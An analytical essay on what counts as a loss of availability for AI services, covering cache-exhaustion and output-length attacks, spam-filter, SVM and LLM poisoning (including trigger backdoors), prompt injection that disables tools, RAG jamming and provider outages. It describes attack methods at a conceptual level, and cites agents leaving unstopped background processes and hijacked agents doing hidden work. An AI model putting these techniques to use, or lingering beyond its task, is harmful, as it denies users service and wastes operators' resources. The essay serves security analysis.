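A full cache causes two kinds of delay. If the scheduler admits requests strictly in order of arrival, a request that needs more memory than is available holds up every request behind it, even those that would fit. And if requests that are already running need more memory, the scheduler has to interrupt one of them. Recent versions of vLLM, a widely used serving program, discard the interrupted request's intermediate results and recompute them later.

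Wang, Fan and colleagues built an attack on this behaviour, called Fill and Squeeze. It first fills the cache with requests that produce long answers, then sends cheaper requests that repeatedly push the server over its memory limit. The attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the time between tokens in their own answers, because the server slows down as the cache fills. They compared it with three attacks on output length, including ExtendAttack, which prolongs reasoning. The table gives the average time before normal users saw a first token, in seconds:

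| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze with plain text | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

With plain-text requests, Fill and Squeeze made users of Qwen3-8B wait about 75 times as long on average, and the slowest 1% waited at least 400 seconds. The attack needed 180 requests, costing $0.75 in total. Engorgio used 4,613 requests, cost $1.18 and had no effect on the wait.

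The same table weakens the claim that length attacks do little. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone raised the average wait about 166-fold and did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain text. LoopLLM, which hardly affected other users in the first test, raised the wait for Qwen3-8B twelvefold and caused 1,104 interruptions, a sign that the cache was filling up. Fill and Squeeze also relies on long answers to fill the cache. These results suggest that long answers do little to other users until memory runs out, when they can do much more harm.

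This helps reconcile the results with those of Miao and colleagues, who attacked their own server and report that, in extreme cases, the attack exhausted the accelerator and the service failed completely. Most studies of output length measure only how much longer the attacked answer becomes, not whether other users have to wait.

Neither experiment ran on a commercial service, so "production" overstates the setting. Wang, Fan and colleagues used vLLM's default settings, with no input filters or per-customer memory limits, and trained their estimator of cache use on matching hardware. Spreading the model over four accelerators instead of two greatly reduced the delays, and using eight made the attack ineffective. When the researchers replayed real traffic patterns, however, the attack was up to 40% cheaper at busy times, because ordinary users had already filled part of the cache.

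### Who loses access?

Using more tokens, memory or money is not in itself a loss of availability. NIST's definition of an availability breakdown concerns the access of "other users or processes", so one has to find out who lost access.

If Fill and Squeeze makes other customers wait minutes for a chatbot, they have lost timely access to it by any ordinary standard. But only the attacker waits when they make a model produce a 30,000-token answer on a server with plenty of spare capacity. Wang, Fan and colleagues call such attacks "self-inflicted". These attacks don't meet NIST's definition, although they still use electricity and may cost the provider money.

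OverThink delays only the victim's own request. That delay still counts if it makes the answer too late, because "other users" most naturally means users other than the attacker, not users other than the sender. NIST supports this reading in its discussion of injected instructions, where it describes the attacker as a third party and notes that the system's main user is often the one harmed.

At an assumed 100 tokens a second, the 7,280 extra tokens in the SQuAD test would take about 73 seconds to generate, which is too long for some uses and harmless for others. Kumar and colleagues measured tokens rather than missed deadlines, so their results show that the attack could violate availability but not how often it would.

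When extra tokens raise the bill without causing a delay, the user still gets the answer. Kumar and colleagues give a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 7,280 extra tokens cost almost $2. At the $10 they give for GPT-5, the same number of tokens costs about 7 cents. A developer who pays per token bears this cost, but if the user has a free account or a fixed subscription, the company behind the application pays it.

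Security catalogues classify this case differently. The 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes "unbounded consumption". This category covers excessive use of a model that leads to denial of service, slower service, financial loss or the copying of the model through repeated queries. It replaced the narrower "model denial of service". An attack that only raises the bill clearly belongs in the new category.

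MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists denial of service separately from "cost harvesting", which means making a victim's service more expensive to run. A single input, such as a sponge example, can both slow the service down and raise the provider's electricity bill.

NIST's definition, unlike OWASP's category, excludes the case where only the bill grows, because access continues. The general scheme for federal systems described earlier supports this exclusion, because it uses financial loss to grade how serious a loss of availability is, so financial loss can't also be what makes it a loss of availability. OWASP's broader category is useful to an operator who wants to find every way uncontrolled use could cause harm. ATLAS's division is better for describing an incident, because it separates a customer who couldn't use the service from a company that paid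 too much for a service that worked.

Extra cost can still lead to a loss of availability if the money runs out. As with a phone's battery, this depends on how much would normally have been left. Suppose a company normally spends $20 a day on a model and has a hard limit of $900 for a 30-day month, which leaves $300 unspent. An attack that raises the daily cost to $28 brings the total to $840, and nobody loses access. If the attack raises it to $60, the company reaches its limit after 15 days and its users have no service for the rest of the month.

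Token limits can have the same effect within a single request. Kumar and colleagues warn that extra reasoning may use up the allowed output or the space a model has for its input and output, so the user pays for an incomplete or empty answer. This is an immediate loss of availability because the user doesn't get a usable answer.

### Agents that don't stop

An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as running a program or searching the web, and reads the result before choosing the next. The model's output limit caps the length of a single answer, but an agent can call the model again after each answer ends. Unless something limits the whole task, the agent may continue indefinitely.

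An agent's token use can rise faster than the number of steps, because the agent often rereads the whole history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a task of 20 steps reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 210,000 tokens. A task of 200 steps reads 20.1 million, about 96 times as many for ten times the steps. Storing intermediate results in the KV cache and reusing them reduces the computation but takes up memory.

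An attacker can cause extra steps on purpose. Kumar and colleagues describe OTora, an attack that first makes an agent call its tools too often and then prolongs the reasoning between the calls. CORBA, one of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues review, spreads instructions that copy themselves from one agent to another. If each agent passes the message on to two more, one message becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, and the spread continues until every agent that can receive it is busy. Users then lose access to those agents, even if each exchange is short.

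LeechHijack, which appears in the same survey, adds the attacker's tasks to an agent's work while the agent's answers still look normal. The victim pays for the extra computation. This is theft of resources, and it becomes an availability violation only if the extra work delays the victim's answers, uses up a quota or takes capacity from other users.

Agents can also get stuck in a loop without an attacker. For example, an agent may keep sending the same request to a tool that returns an error every time, so the user never gets a result. This is a loss of availability under the general federal definition but not an availability breakdown, because NIST uses that term only for deliberate interference.

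The agent may also finish its task but leave processes running. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which agents that control a computer started background processes with no clear condition for stopping. The user still gets the answer, so at first the only harm is wasted computing capacity. If the processes build up until other programs slow down or can't start, those programs' users lose availability, possibly long after the agent finished its task.

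## Does a prompt but useless answer count?

A prompt but useless answer can be a loss of availability, because the statutory definition requires that people can use information as well as access it. Some researchers consider a model unavailable when it is too inaccurate to use, while others treat wrong answers as violations of integrity and count only late or missing answers as violations of availability.

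### From spam filters to NIST

In machine learning, the broad reading goes back to *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006). Its main example is a program that watches a network and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the program. An availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the program becomes "effectively unusable" and the administrator may have to turn it off.

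*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), by the same group, ties integrity to missed intrusions and availability mostly to false alarms. This makes sense for a program that guards access to something else, such as a website, because customers it mistakes for intruders can't get in. But a program that reads X-rays doesn't guard anything, and its false alarms send healthy patients for another scan without blocking access. Calling that program unavailable requires the 2006 argument that nobody can use a system with so many errors.

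NIST's category of availability poisoning relies on the 2006 argument. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on training that degrade the entire model to "effectively prevent its use". In one of their examples, which doesn't fit this description, operators of an industrial control system retrain an attack detector on data from the running plant. An attacker imitates faulty sensors during training, and the detector later misses real attacks. Under the 2010 scheme this is an integrity violation, and the plant's staff may keep using the detector without noticing anything wrong.

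### How 101 emails can ruin a spam filter

Spam filters provided some of the earliest evidence. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In one test, legitimate emails rose from 16% to 33% of the messages the filter marked as spam.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, turned this into a deliberate attack on SpamBayes, a popular filter. SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

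score(*w*) = *H* × *S*(*w*) ÷ (*H* × *S*(*w*) + *S* × *H*(*w*)),

where *H* and *S* are the numbers of legitimate and spam emails in the training data, and *H*(*w*) and *S*(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word. It adjusts the scores of rare words towards a preset value, then combines up to 150 of the most telling words into a score for the whole message. By default, it treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9 and as "unsure" in between.

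The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim emails that contain tens of thousands of ordinary words.
2. The victim's organisation periodically retrains the filter on all incoming mail. It labels the attack emails as spam, which they are.
3. The spam scores of the ordinary words rise.
4. The filter starts to reject legitimate emails that contain those words.

Suppose the training data contain 5,000 legitimate emails and 5,000 spam emails. A colleague's surname appears in ten legitimate emails and no spam, so its score is 0 before the adjustment for rare words. After 101 attack emails that include the name, its score is 5,000 × 101 ÷ (5,000 × 101 + 5,101 × 10), or about 0.91. If the attack emails also include a more common word, found in 100 legitimate emails and five spam ones, its score rises from 0.05 to 0.51. The attack therefore has the most effect on names and jargon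 that are rare in spam, which are normally the best evidence that an email is genuine.

With 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, attack emails built from 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 2010 paper by Barreno and colleagues gives a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack emails. The table shows what happened to legitimate mail:

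| Words in the attack emails | Accepted | Marked as spam | Marked as unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 0% | 2.5% |
| An English dictionary | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Common Usenet words | 47% | 24% | 29% |
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 83% | 12% |

The Usenet list works better than the dictionary because it includes slang and common misspellings. The 1% figure understates the attack's size, though, because the attack emails are very long. When the Usenet attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined.

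This attack may make both the recipients' mail and the filter unavailable. Legitimate emails don't arrive on time, so the mail is unavailable even on the narrow reading. The filter still classifies every message promptly and catches nearly all spam, so it is unavailable only on the broad reading. If the users turn it off, they get their legitimate mail again along with the spam, which may be what the attacker wanted.

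Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which blocks one expected email. A contractor could use it to stop a customer from seeing a rival's bid, by sending spam that contains the names of the rival, its products and its employees. With 300 attack emails and a training set of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in the target email was enough to change its classification in 60% of cases. Nelson and colleagues call this a targeted availability attack, but NIST classifies poisoning that affects only a few chosen inputs as an attack on integrity.

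### Calculating the most harmful training example

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, treated poisoning as an optimisation problem. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with a boundary, and tries to leave a wide margin on either side of it. The attacker adds one training example *x*′ with a wrong label *y*′, and chooses it to maximise

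Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ₖ *f*(*x*ₖ)),

where *f* is the classifier trained on the original data plus (*x*′, *y*′). The sum covers a separate set of examples that the attacker uses to measure the damage. Each correct label *y*ₖ is +1 or −1, so a term is zero when the classifier gets that example right with room to spare, and grows as the classifier gets it more wrong.

This is a two-level problem because every change to *x*′ changes the trained classifier. The attacker maximises errors, while the training inside the same formula minimises them. Retraining for every possible image would take far too long. Biggio and colleagues avoided this by showing that a small change to *x*′ moves the boundary smoothly, as long as the same examples still determine its position, so they could calculate which small change would do the most damage. Their method copies an example from one class, gives it the other class's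 label, changes it slightly in the direction that increases errors most, updates the classifier, and repeats until the further increase is negligible.

They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they present, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run started with a copied image with a flipped label, which did much less damage than the final image. The results varied a lot between runs. The attacker knew all the training data, although a similar dataset could be used instead.

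Vassilev and colleagues cite this as availability poisoning. But a classifier with a 20% error rate is still right four times out of five, compared with half the time for guessing. Some users would abandon it and others wouldn't. An attack can therefore count as availability poisoning because it lowers accuracy across the board, even if nobody has lost the use of the model.

### Poisoning larger models

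There is less evidence for language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier surveys of poisoning focused on image models.

Degrading a large language model's overall performance through its training data looks difficult. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. An attacker can replace some of this text by buying web domains that appear in a published dataset and changing their content, but matching the 1% share in the spam-filter attack would take 110 billion tokens.

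In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues planted documents in training data that taught models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally. The researchers call this a denial-of-service attack, but NIST's index lists attacks with triggers under integrity and privacy.

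Attackers can also interfere when several participants adapt an existing model together. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) studies this for LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original parameters fixed and trains pairs of small matrices, whose products it adds to those parameters. A poisoning attack made five language models less accurate and less fluent, and disproportionately affected small models such as GPT-2.

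### The case for the narrow reading

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) follows the narrow reading. It describes availability attacks as aiming to exhaust a service's resources, such as processors, memory and usage limits, and treats poisoning and injected instructions as separate threats. Gu and colleagues mostly do the same, contrasting attacks that make an answer take more resources or time with attacks that aim for a wrong one. But elsewhere they write that availability attacks reduce a model's "usefulness or serviceability", and usefulness surely includes accuracy.

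The narrow reading is easier to apply, because an operator only has to time the model's responses. Every model makes mistakes, so the broad reading also requires someone to decide how much inaccuracy counts as unavailability. That threshold will differ between a film recommender and a cancer test. But the threshold for speed also depends on the application, because "timely" has no fixed value.

One attack can violate both availability and integrity, which weakens the stronger objection that the broad reading of availability covers cases that belong to integrity. Ransomware, for example, makes a file unusable by altering it without permission, and poisoning can do the same to a model. NIST's definition of an integrity violation, under which the system's outputs serve the attacker's objective, allows this overlap because that objective may simply be to make the model useless. NIST's diagram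 of attacks shows availability and integrity violations as separate circles, but several kinds of poisoning appear in both.

### Three hard cases

Consider first a classifier at chance level. If two classes are equally common and the classifier is right with probability *a* for each, one answer provides

1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

bits of information about the correct class. That is 0.71 bits at 95% accuracy, 0.39 at 85% and zero at 50%. A user of the chance-level classifier gets a reply on time, but it contains no information about the question, much like an encrypted file without the key. It is hard to see how this could satisfy a definition that requires access to and use of information. (A classifier that is *always* wrong provides a full bit, since anyone who knows about the problem can reverse its answers. Its failure is one of integrity.)

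However, users may not realise that the answers are random. Barreno and colleagues note in the 2010 paper that people who detect such a failure may abandon the system, but that the risks can be even greater if they don't detect it. Until users notice, the more urgent problem is that they act on wrong answers.

The second case is a model that fails for one group. Suppose a speech recogniser is right 95% of the time for all users, and 5% of them share an accent. If an attack lowers accuracy to 50% for that group, overall accuracy falls only to 92.75%. Barreno and colleagues (2006) classify making a system unusable for one person or service as a targeted availability violation, but Vassilev and colleagues classify poisoning of a whole "subpopulation" as targeted poisoning, and so under integrity.

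Barreno and colleagues' classification is closer to how people treat ordinary outages. A website that fails only in Scotland is unavailable there, whatever its global uptime. NIST's definition of an availability breakdown refers to "other users" and doesn't require that all of them lose access. There has to be some lower limit, or every mistake would be a small outage for the person who received it. One sensible limit is to count only persistent failures, since a speaker can try again after one bad transcript but can't use a program that never transcribes their speech correctly.

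Finally, a model may return an empty reply within a second. Both readings count this as a loss of availability because the answer is missing. But random letters are no more useful than an empty reply, and it would be odd if an attacker could turn an availability violation into an integrity violation by adding them. If the narrow reading treats gibberish as a missing answer, it too depends on the reply's content.

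A better dividing line may be whether the user can tell that the reply is useless. Someone who gets a blank page or gibberish knows to look elsewhere and has mainly lost access, whereas a convincing false answer misleads the user, which is the harm that integrity is supposed to prevent. This test works well for single replies but less well for the chance-level classifier, whose failure becomes apparent only after many answers.

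### Injected instructions that disable functions

A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so instructions hidden in a web page or document can disable a service as well as slow it down. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated several ways to do this, using Bing Chat and test applications built on GPT-4.

One injected instruction told the model it was not allowed to use its tools, such as web search. Others made it corrupt its search queries or the results it passed on, for example by replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like it. A person may not see the difference, but a search engine treats them as different characters. Another instruction told the model to begin its reply with the marker that signals the end of a text, so the user received nothing. These were demonstrations on individual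 examples, and the paper doesn't give success rates.

NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. The empty reply violates availability on either reading. Disabling search is a partial loss of availability, since the user can still ask for the capital of France but not for today's train times. NIST's definition covers this loss because it includes access to a system's functionality as well as its outputs. Corrupted search results are harder to classify. If they are obviously garbled, the user has lost the search function, but if they look normal and lead to a wrong summary, the main harm is to integrity.

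### Planted documents and false refusals

Some attacks make a system decline to answer. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed that an attacker can do this to chatbots that base their answers on documents they look up. The attacker adds a single "blocker" document to the collection to block the answer to a chosen question. They call this attack jamming.

The first part of the document resembles the question, so that the search step selects the document. The second makes the model reply that it lacks the information or that an answer would be unsafe. This part can be a plain instruction, but the researchers also developed a method that doesn't use one. The method starts with arbitrary tokens, replaces them step by step and keeps the changes that bring the system's reply closer to a chosen refusal. The attacker needs to see the replies but doesn't need to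 know which language model or search component the system uses. The attack worked better on some models than others, and existing safety scores did not reflect how vulnerable a model was to jamming.

The user of a jammed system gets a prompt, polite and grammatical reply, and a monitoring program would record a success. But the user still can't access information in the collection that they are entitled to see. The reply that the information isn't there may also be false, and the user can't easily tell it from a reply given when the information really is missing. Jamming therefore violates both availability and integrity.

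Other attacks use the safety filter, a separate model that checks requests and blocks harmful ones. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short strings that make the filter reject any request containing them. The attacker has to get the string into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with a prompt template in the victim's software. Harmless-looking strings of about 30 characters made Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter block more than 97% of requests.

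As with the spam filter, false alarms from a program that guards access keep legitimate users out. The language model behind the filter may be working perfectly, but the service is unavailable to them, even if the refusal arrives in milliseconds. Refusing a request that the user was never entitled to make is not a loss of availability, just as turning a stranger away at a login page is not.

### Robots that decline to act

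Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a spoken or written instruction into movements. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes an attack that alters the image so that the model stops acting and ignores later instructions. One step of the attack searches for the wordings of the instruction most likely to get the robot moving again, and the other changes the image until the robot stays still despite them. In tests on three models and four robotics benchmarks, the attack succeeded about three quarters of the time on average.

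Gu and colleagues call denial of action "availability-adjacent" and discuss it separately because it requires no extra computation. That boundary makes sense for a survey of latency attacks, but the statutory definition doesn't depend on how much computation an attack uses. Someone who tells a robot to fetch medicine and watches it stand still has lost the use of the robot. NIST's definition of an integrity violation may also fit, because "do nothing" is the output the attacker wanted.

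As with a car that stops at the roadside, the harm depends on the situation, but the user loses availability whenever the robot should have moved. If it stopped because a person really was in the way, it did what its users needed.

### Data owners who poison their own data

Sometimes the person who poisons the data owns it. Photographers and ordinary social media users may want to publish pictures without letting companies train models on them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed adding faint noise to each picture before publication. They chose the noise δ to solve

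min over *w* of the average of [min over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*, *w*)],

where *w* stands for the model's parameters and *L* measures its error on a picture *x* with label *y*. Biggio and colleagues looked for the training example that maximised later errors, whereas this noise makes errors during training as small as possible. The noise gives away the label, so the model learns to recognise the noise and picks up little about what the pictures show. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a model trained on the protected pictures was right only about 20% of the time on ordinary ones, compared with about 95% for a model trained on clean pictures.

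Technically this is availability poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe nearly the same technique as an attack, in which an adversary leaves the labels alone and adds noise to the training examples. The difference is authorization. ISO/IEC's definition protects access by an "authorized entity", and a company that collects pictures without permission isn't one for those pictures. The owner hasn't violated the pictures' integrity either, because owners may modify their own data. If the owner had sold the company a licence to train on the pictures and then secretly added the noise, the company would have a good case that it had been attacked.

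A patient whose clinic relies on a model trained on protected pictures gets a useless service despite having taken nobody's data. On the broad reading, the patient has lost availability, although it seems fairer to blame the company that trained and sold the model than the photographer.

This conflict rarely arises in practice, because the noise ruins a model only if it covers nearly all the training data. If one picture in a thousand is protected, the model learns from the other 999. Training methods designed to resist small changes to images can recover much of the accuracy, so the protection may not last.

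### What the choice of reading changes

The choice of reading affects what an operator monitors. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning, unlike attacks that only slow a model down, degrades a model so much that standard accuracy measures usually reveal it. An availability team that follows the narrow reading will watch only response times and won't notice a model whose answers have become no better than guesses. On the broad reading, the team also has to test the model on questions with known answers and break down the results by group, so that it notices a failure like the speech recogniser's.

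The choice of reading also affects how people think about switching a model off. On the narrow reading, an operator who shuts down a chance-level classifier gives up availability to protect integrity, and so may hesitate. On the broad reading, the classifier is already unavailable. Operators usually remedy poisoning by returning to an earlier version of the model or removing the bad training data. Adding servers, which helps with an overload, would not correct the model's answers.

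The difference may cost the most in contracts. A provider that promises 99.5% availability and measures it by whether replies arrive can return random answers for a month without owing the customer anything. A customer who wants the broad reading should write a minimum accuracy into the contract, along with the test set used to measure it.

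## Is an outage without an attacker an availability violation?

An outage without an attacker is a loss of availability under the general federal definition, but not an availability breakdown, a category NIST reserves for deliberate interference.

Most of the definitions of availability in NIST's glossary don't mention a cause, but one "measures an attacker's ability to disrupt or prevent access to services or data". Cronin takes the broader view that availability can fall inadvertently, when hardware, software or infrastructure fails, or intentionally, through an attack.

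Researchers who study attacks have a good reason to treat them separately from accidents. Past accidents help predict future accidents but are a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose one request in a million crashes a server. With 100,000 ordinary requests a day, the server crashes about once every ten days. An attacker who has found such a request can crash the server each time it restarts.

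### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as readiness for correct service and separates what users experience from what caused it. A fault is the cause, such as a programming mistake or a broken cable. An error is the part of the system's state that the fault makes incorrect. A failure occurs when the error reaches users and the service becomes incorrect. The outage is the period of incorrect service that follows, whether users get wrong results or nothing at all.

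For example, suppose the program that assigns requests to a model has a bug that affects only very long requests. This fault lies dormant until somebody sends one. The program then wrongly records that its memory is full (an error) and refuses all further requests (a failure). A lawyer with a long contract and an attacker who knows about the bug could send the same request and cause the same outage, but only the attacker's request would be a malicious fault.

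Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether people caused them, whether they affect hardware or software, and whether anybody meant harm. Of the 31 combinations they consider likely, six are malicious. The other 25 include natural wear, mistakes, incompetence and deliberate trade-offs, such as leaving out a protection to save money. These figures count kinds of fault, so they don't show how often each kind occurs.

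### Outages at OpenAI and Anthropic

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's outage of 9–10 June 2025 began when an automatic daily update restarted the network software on many GPU servers. The restart conflicted with another program and deleted the servers' network routes, which disconnected them from the rest of the service. At the peak, about 35% of requests to ChatGPT failed, as did about 25% of requests through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. Full recovery took 15 hours and 24 minutes, partly because engineers had no tool for reconnecting the servers quickly. OpenAI's report gives error rates but not the number of people affected.

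A 25% error rate can stop an agent completely, even though a person can cope with it by asking again. If failures are independent and an agent needs 20 successful requests in a row, its chance of finishing without a retry is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Retrying helps the agent but can make the outage worse. OpenAI reports that in another outage, which began with a configuration change, failed logins caused more retries, which put additional load on other parts of the system.

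An accident can overload a service much as a flood of hostile traffic can. On 14 July 2026, a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI (2026) reports that some users couldn't load the site or sign in for about 40 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. Eleven days later, an incompatible configuration update disrupted logins, conversations and image generation for two periods of 51 and 34 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026).

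Users can lose a function while the provider's own systems are working. On 12 and 13 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude had trouble reading users' mail and calendars for 24 hours and 37 minutes. Anthropic (2026) attributes this to an outage at Microsoft 365, which holds the data. Avižienis and colleagues describe this kind of chain, in which one system's failure is an external fault for the next. Claude could still answer other questions, but users who needed it to search their email had lost that function.

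### What the published uptime figures count

OpenAI (2026) reports 99.99% uptime for its APIs and 99.91% for ChatGPT from December 2025 to March 2026. It warns that these figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ. The difference can be large. For example, the outage that retries made worse affected users of the Free and Go plans most.

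Anthropic (2026) reports 99.36% uptime for its website claude.ai over the 90 days to 26 August 2026, or about 14 hours of downtime, and 99.46% for its API. An outside tracker gives worse figures. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 166 outages totalling 277 hours since 18 March 2026. If the count ends on 7 October, the date of the latest entry, Anthropic had an outage 5.7% of the time. The page also gives the period as two years, which would make it 1.6%. The tracker seems to count each incident at its full length, even if most requests succeeded or only one feature failed.

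Anthropic's 90 days also include a period of more than 18 days when nobody outside the company could use its newest public model.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States.

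According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a safety finding by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed how serious this was because weaker models could do the same in its tests. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the length of the outage down to two weeks.

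The suspension did not affect all users equally. Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its other models would keep working. An Estonian news report, am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), says that new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, an older model. Existing Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and programs that requested Fable 5 by name also received errors. A casual user might hardly have noticed. A company whose software depended on Fable 5 had to rewrite part of that software or wait.

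Anthropic's status page listed the suspension as an incident, which IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) copied and labelled "minor". The uptime figure for claude.ai evidently excludes the suspension. Anthropic (2026) gave a 90-day uptime of 98.82% on 10 June, before the suspension, and the figure rose by half a percentage point over the summer, even though the company withdrew its newest model during that time. Excluding the suspension is defensible for the website, which stayed up. But Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 of the first 78 days after its release, so its own uptime over that period was at most about 77%.

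### Did users have a right to access?

Several of NIST's alternative definitions, like ISO/IEC's, cover only authorized users' access. American customers of Fable 5 qualified because they had accounts and the order didn't apply to them. They lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other customers.

Foreign customers are a harder case. Their subscriptions were still valid, but the US government had forbidden Anthropic to serve them. If authorization means permission at that moment, they had none and lost nothing that the definition protects. But under this reading, a provider could deliberately switch off its service without violating availability, as long as it cancelled everyone's permission first.

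Avižienis and colleagues quote an older definition of availability, the prevention of "the unauthorized withholding of information", which does not refer to the user. By that standard, withholding a service is a violation only if the provider was not allowed to do it. Anthropic was legally required to withhold Fable 5 from foreigners, so there was no violation in their case. Americans might have a complaint, depending on their contracts. But this definition makes availability depend on a legal judgement that may take years, and users need to know immediately whether they can work.

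It seems clearer to treat the loss of access separately from its justification. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish an outage, which results from a failure, from a shutdown, in which an authorized entity intentionally halts the service. A surgeon who can't open a patient's record during planned maintenance has the same problem as one whose system has crashed, even though the hospital was entitled to do the maintenance. Likewise, foreign customers lost access they had the day before, whether or not the order was a good reason for it.

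### Retirement and capacity limits

Retirement is a shutdown with no planned recovery. Providers retire old models partly because they occupy accelerators that newer models could use. If a customer bought access until a stated date, retiring the model on that date takes away nothing they were promised, but retiring it a month early deprives them of a month of availability.

Retiring a model can disrupt its users' work even when they have notice. A hospital that has spent a year checking one model's answers may have to start again with its successor, and a researcher can no longer repeat an experiment that used the old model. Users of a hosted model can't avoid this by keeping a copy. Still, calling every retired model unavailable forever would make the term much less useful, since the same would apply to every product a company no longer sells.

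Whether a capacity limit violates availability also depends on what the provider promised. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers on some plans use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and charged extra after that. A subscriber who was refused after using up this share had no right to more under the plan. By contrast, Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) records a 58-minute incident on 9 July 2026 in which users of several OpenAI models saw a message that the selected model was "at capacity". Users who still had some of their allowance left were authorized, and they lost timely access.

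A service can become unavailable to some users without any component breaking. If it can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 1,250, at least one in five has to wait or fail. A provider that buys only enough accelerators for a normal day has accepted delays and failures at busy times in return for lower costs. Avižienis and colleagues classify such economic trade-offs as deliberate but non-malicious faults, and note that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

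Sometimes the system that enforces a limit is at fault. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations for having reached their spending limits, and refused their requests. An organisation that had spent its budget would have seen the same refusal. In July, Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026) recorded a similar problem, in which users couldn't select Fable 5 for 71 minutes. The notice that it was available again "without usage credits, as expected" suggests that the system had mistakenly required payment.

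### When the model changes behind the same address

Programs send requests to a hosted model using a name or web address. The provider can connect a different model to that address, and requests will still succeed. Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices and return each total as a bare number. The provider then replaces it with a model that reads invoices more accurately but puts each total in a sentence, which the company's accounting program can't process. The company has lost the function it relied on, even though the provider's uptime is 100%.

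This could be what Avižienis and colleagues call a content failure, in which the service delivers the wrong information, rather than a timing failure. It is also unsignalled, because nobody warns the user. It doesn't fit their definition of an integrity violation very well, since that requires an improper alteration and the provider is entitled to update its own model. Availability fits better, because the company is authorized to use the service but can't use what it gets.

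However, a service fails only if it departs from its function, and the provider and the company may disagree about what that function was. Silently replacing the model is a failure if the provider sold access to one fixed version, but not if it promised only its latest model, because the company was then relying on behaviour that nobody had guaranteed. Avižienis and colleagues allow for a third possibility, in which the service meets its written specification but the specification didn't describe what users needed. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

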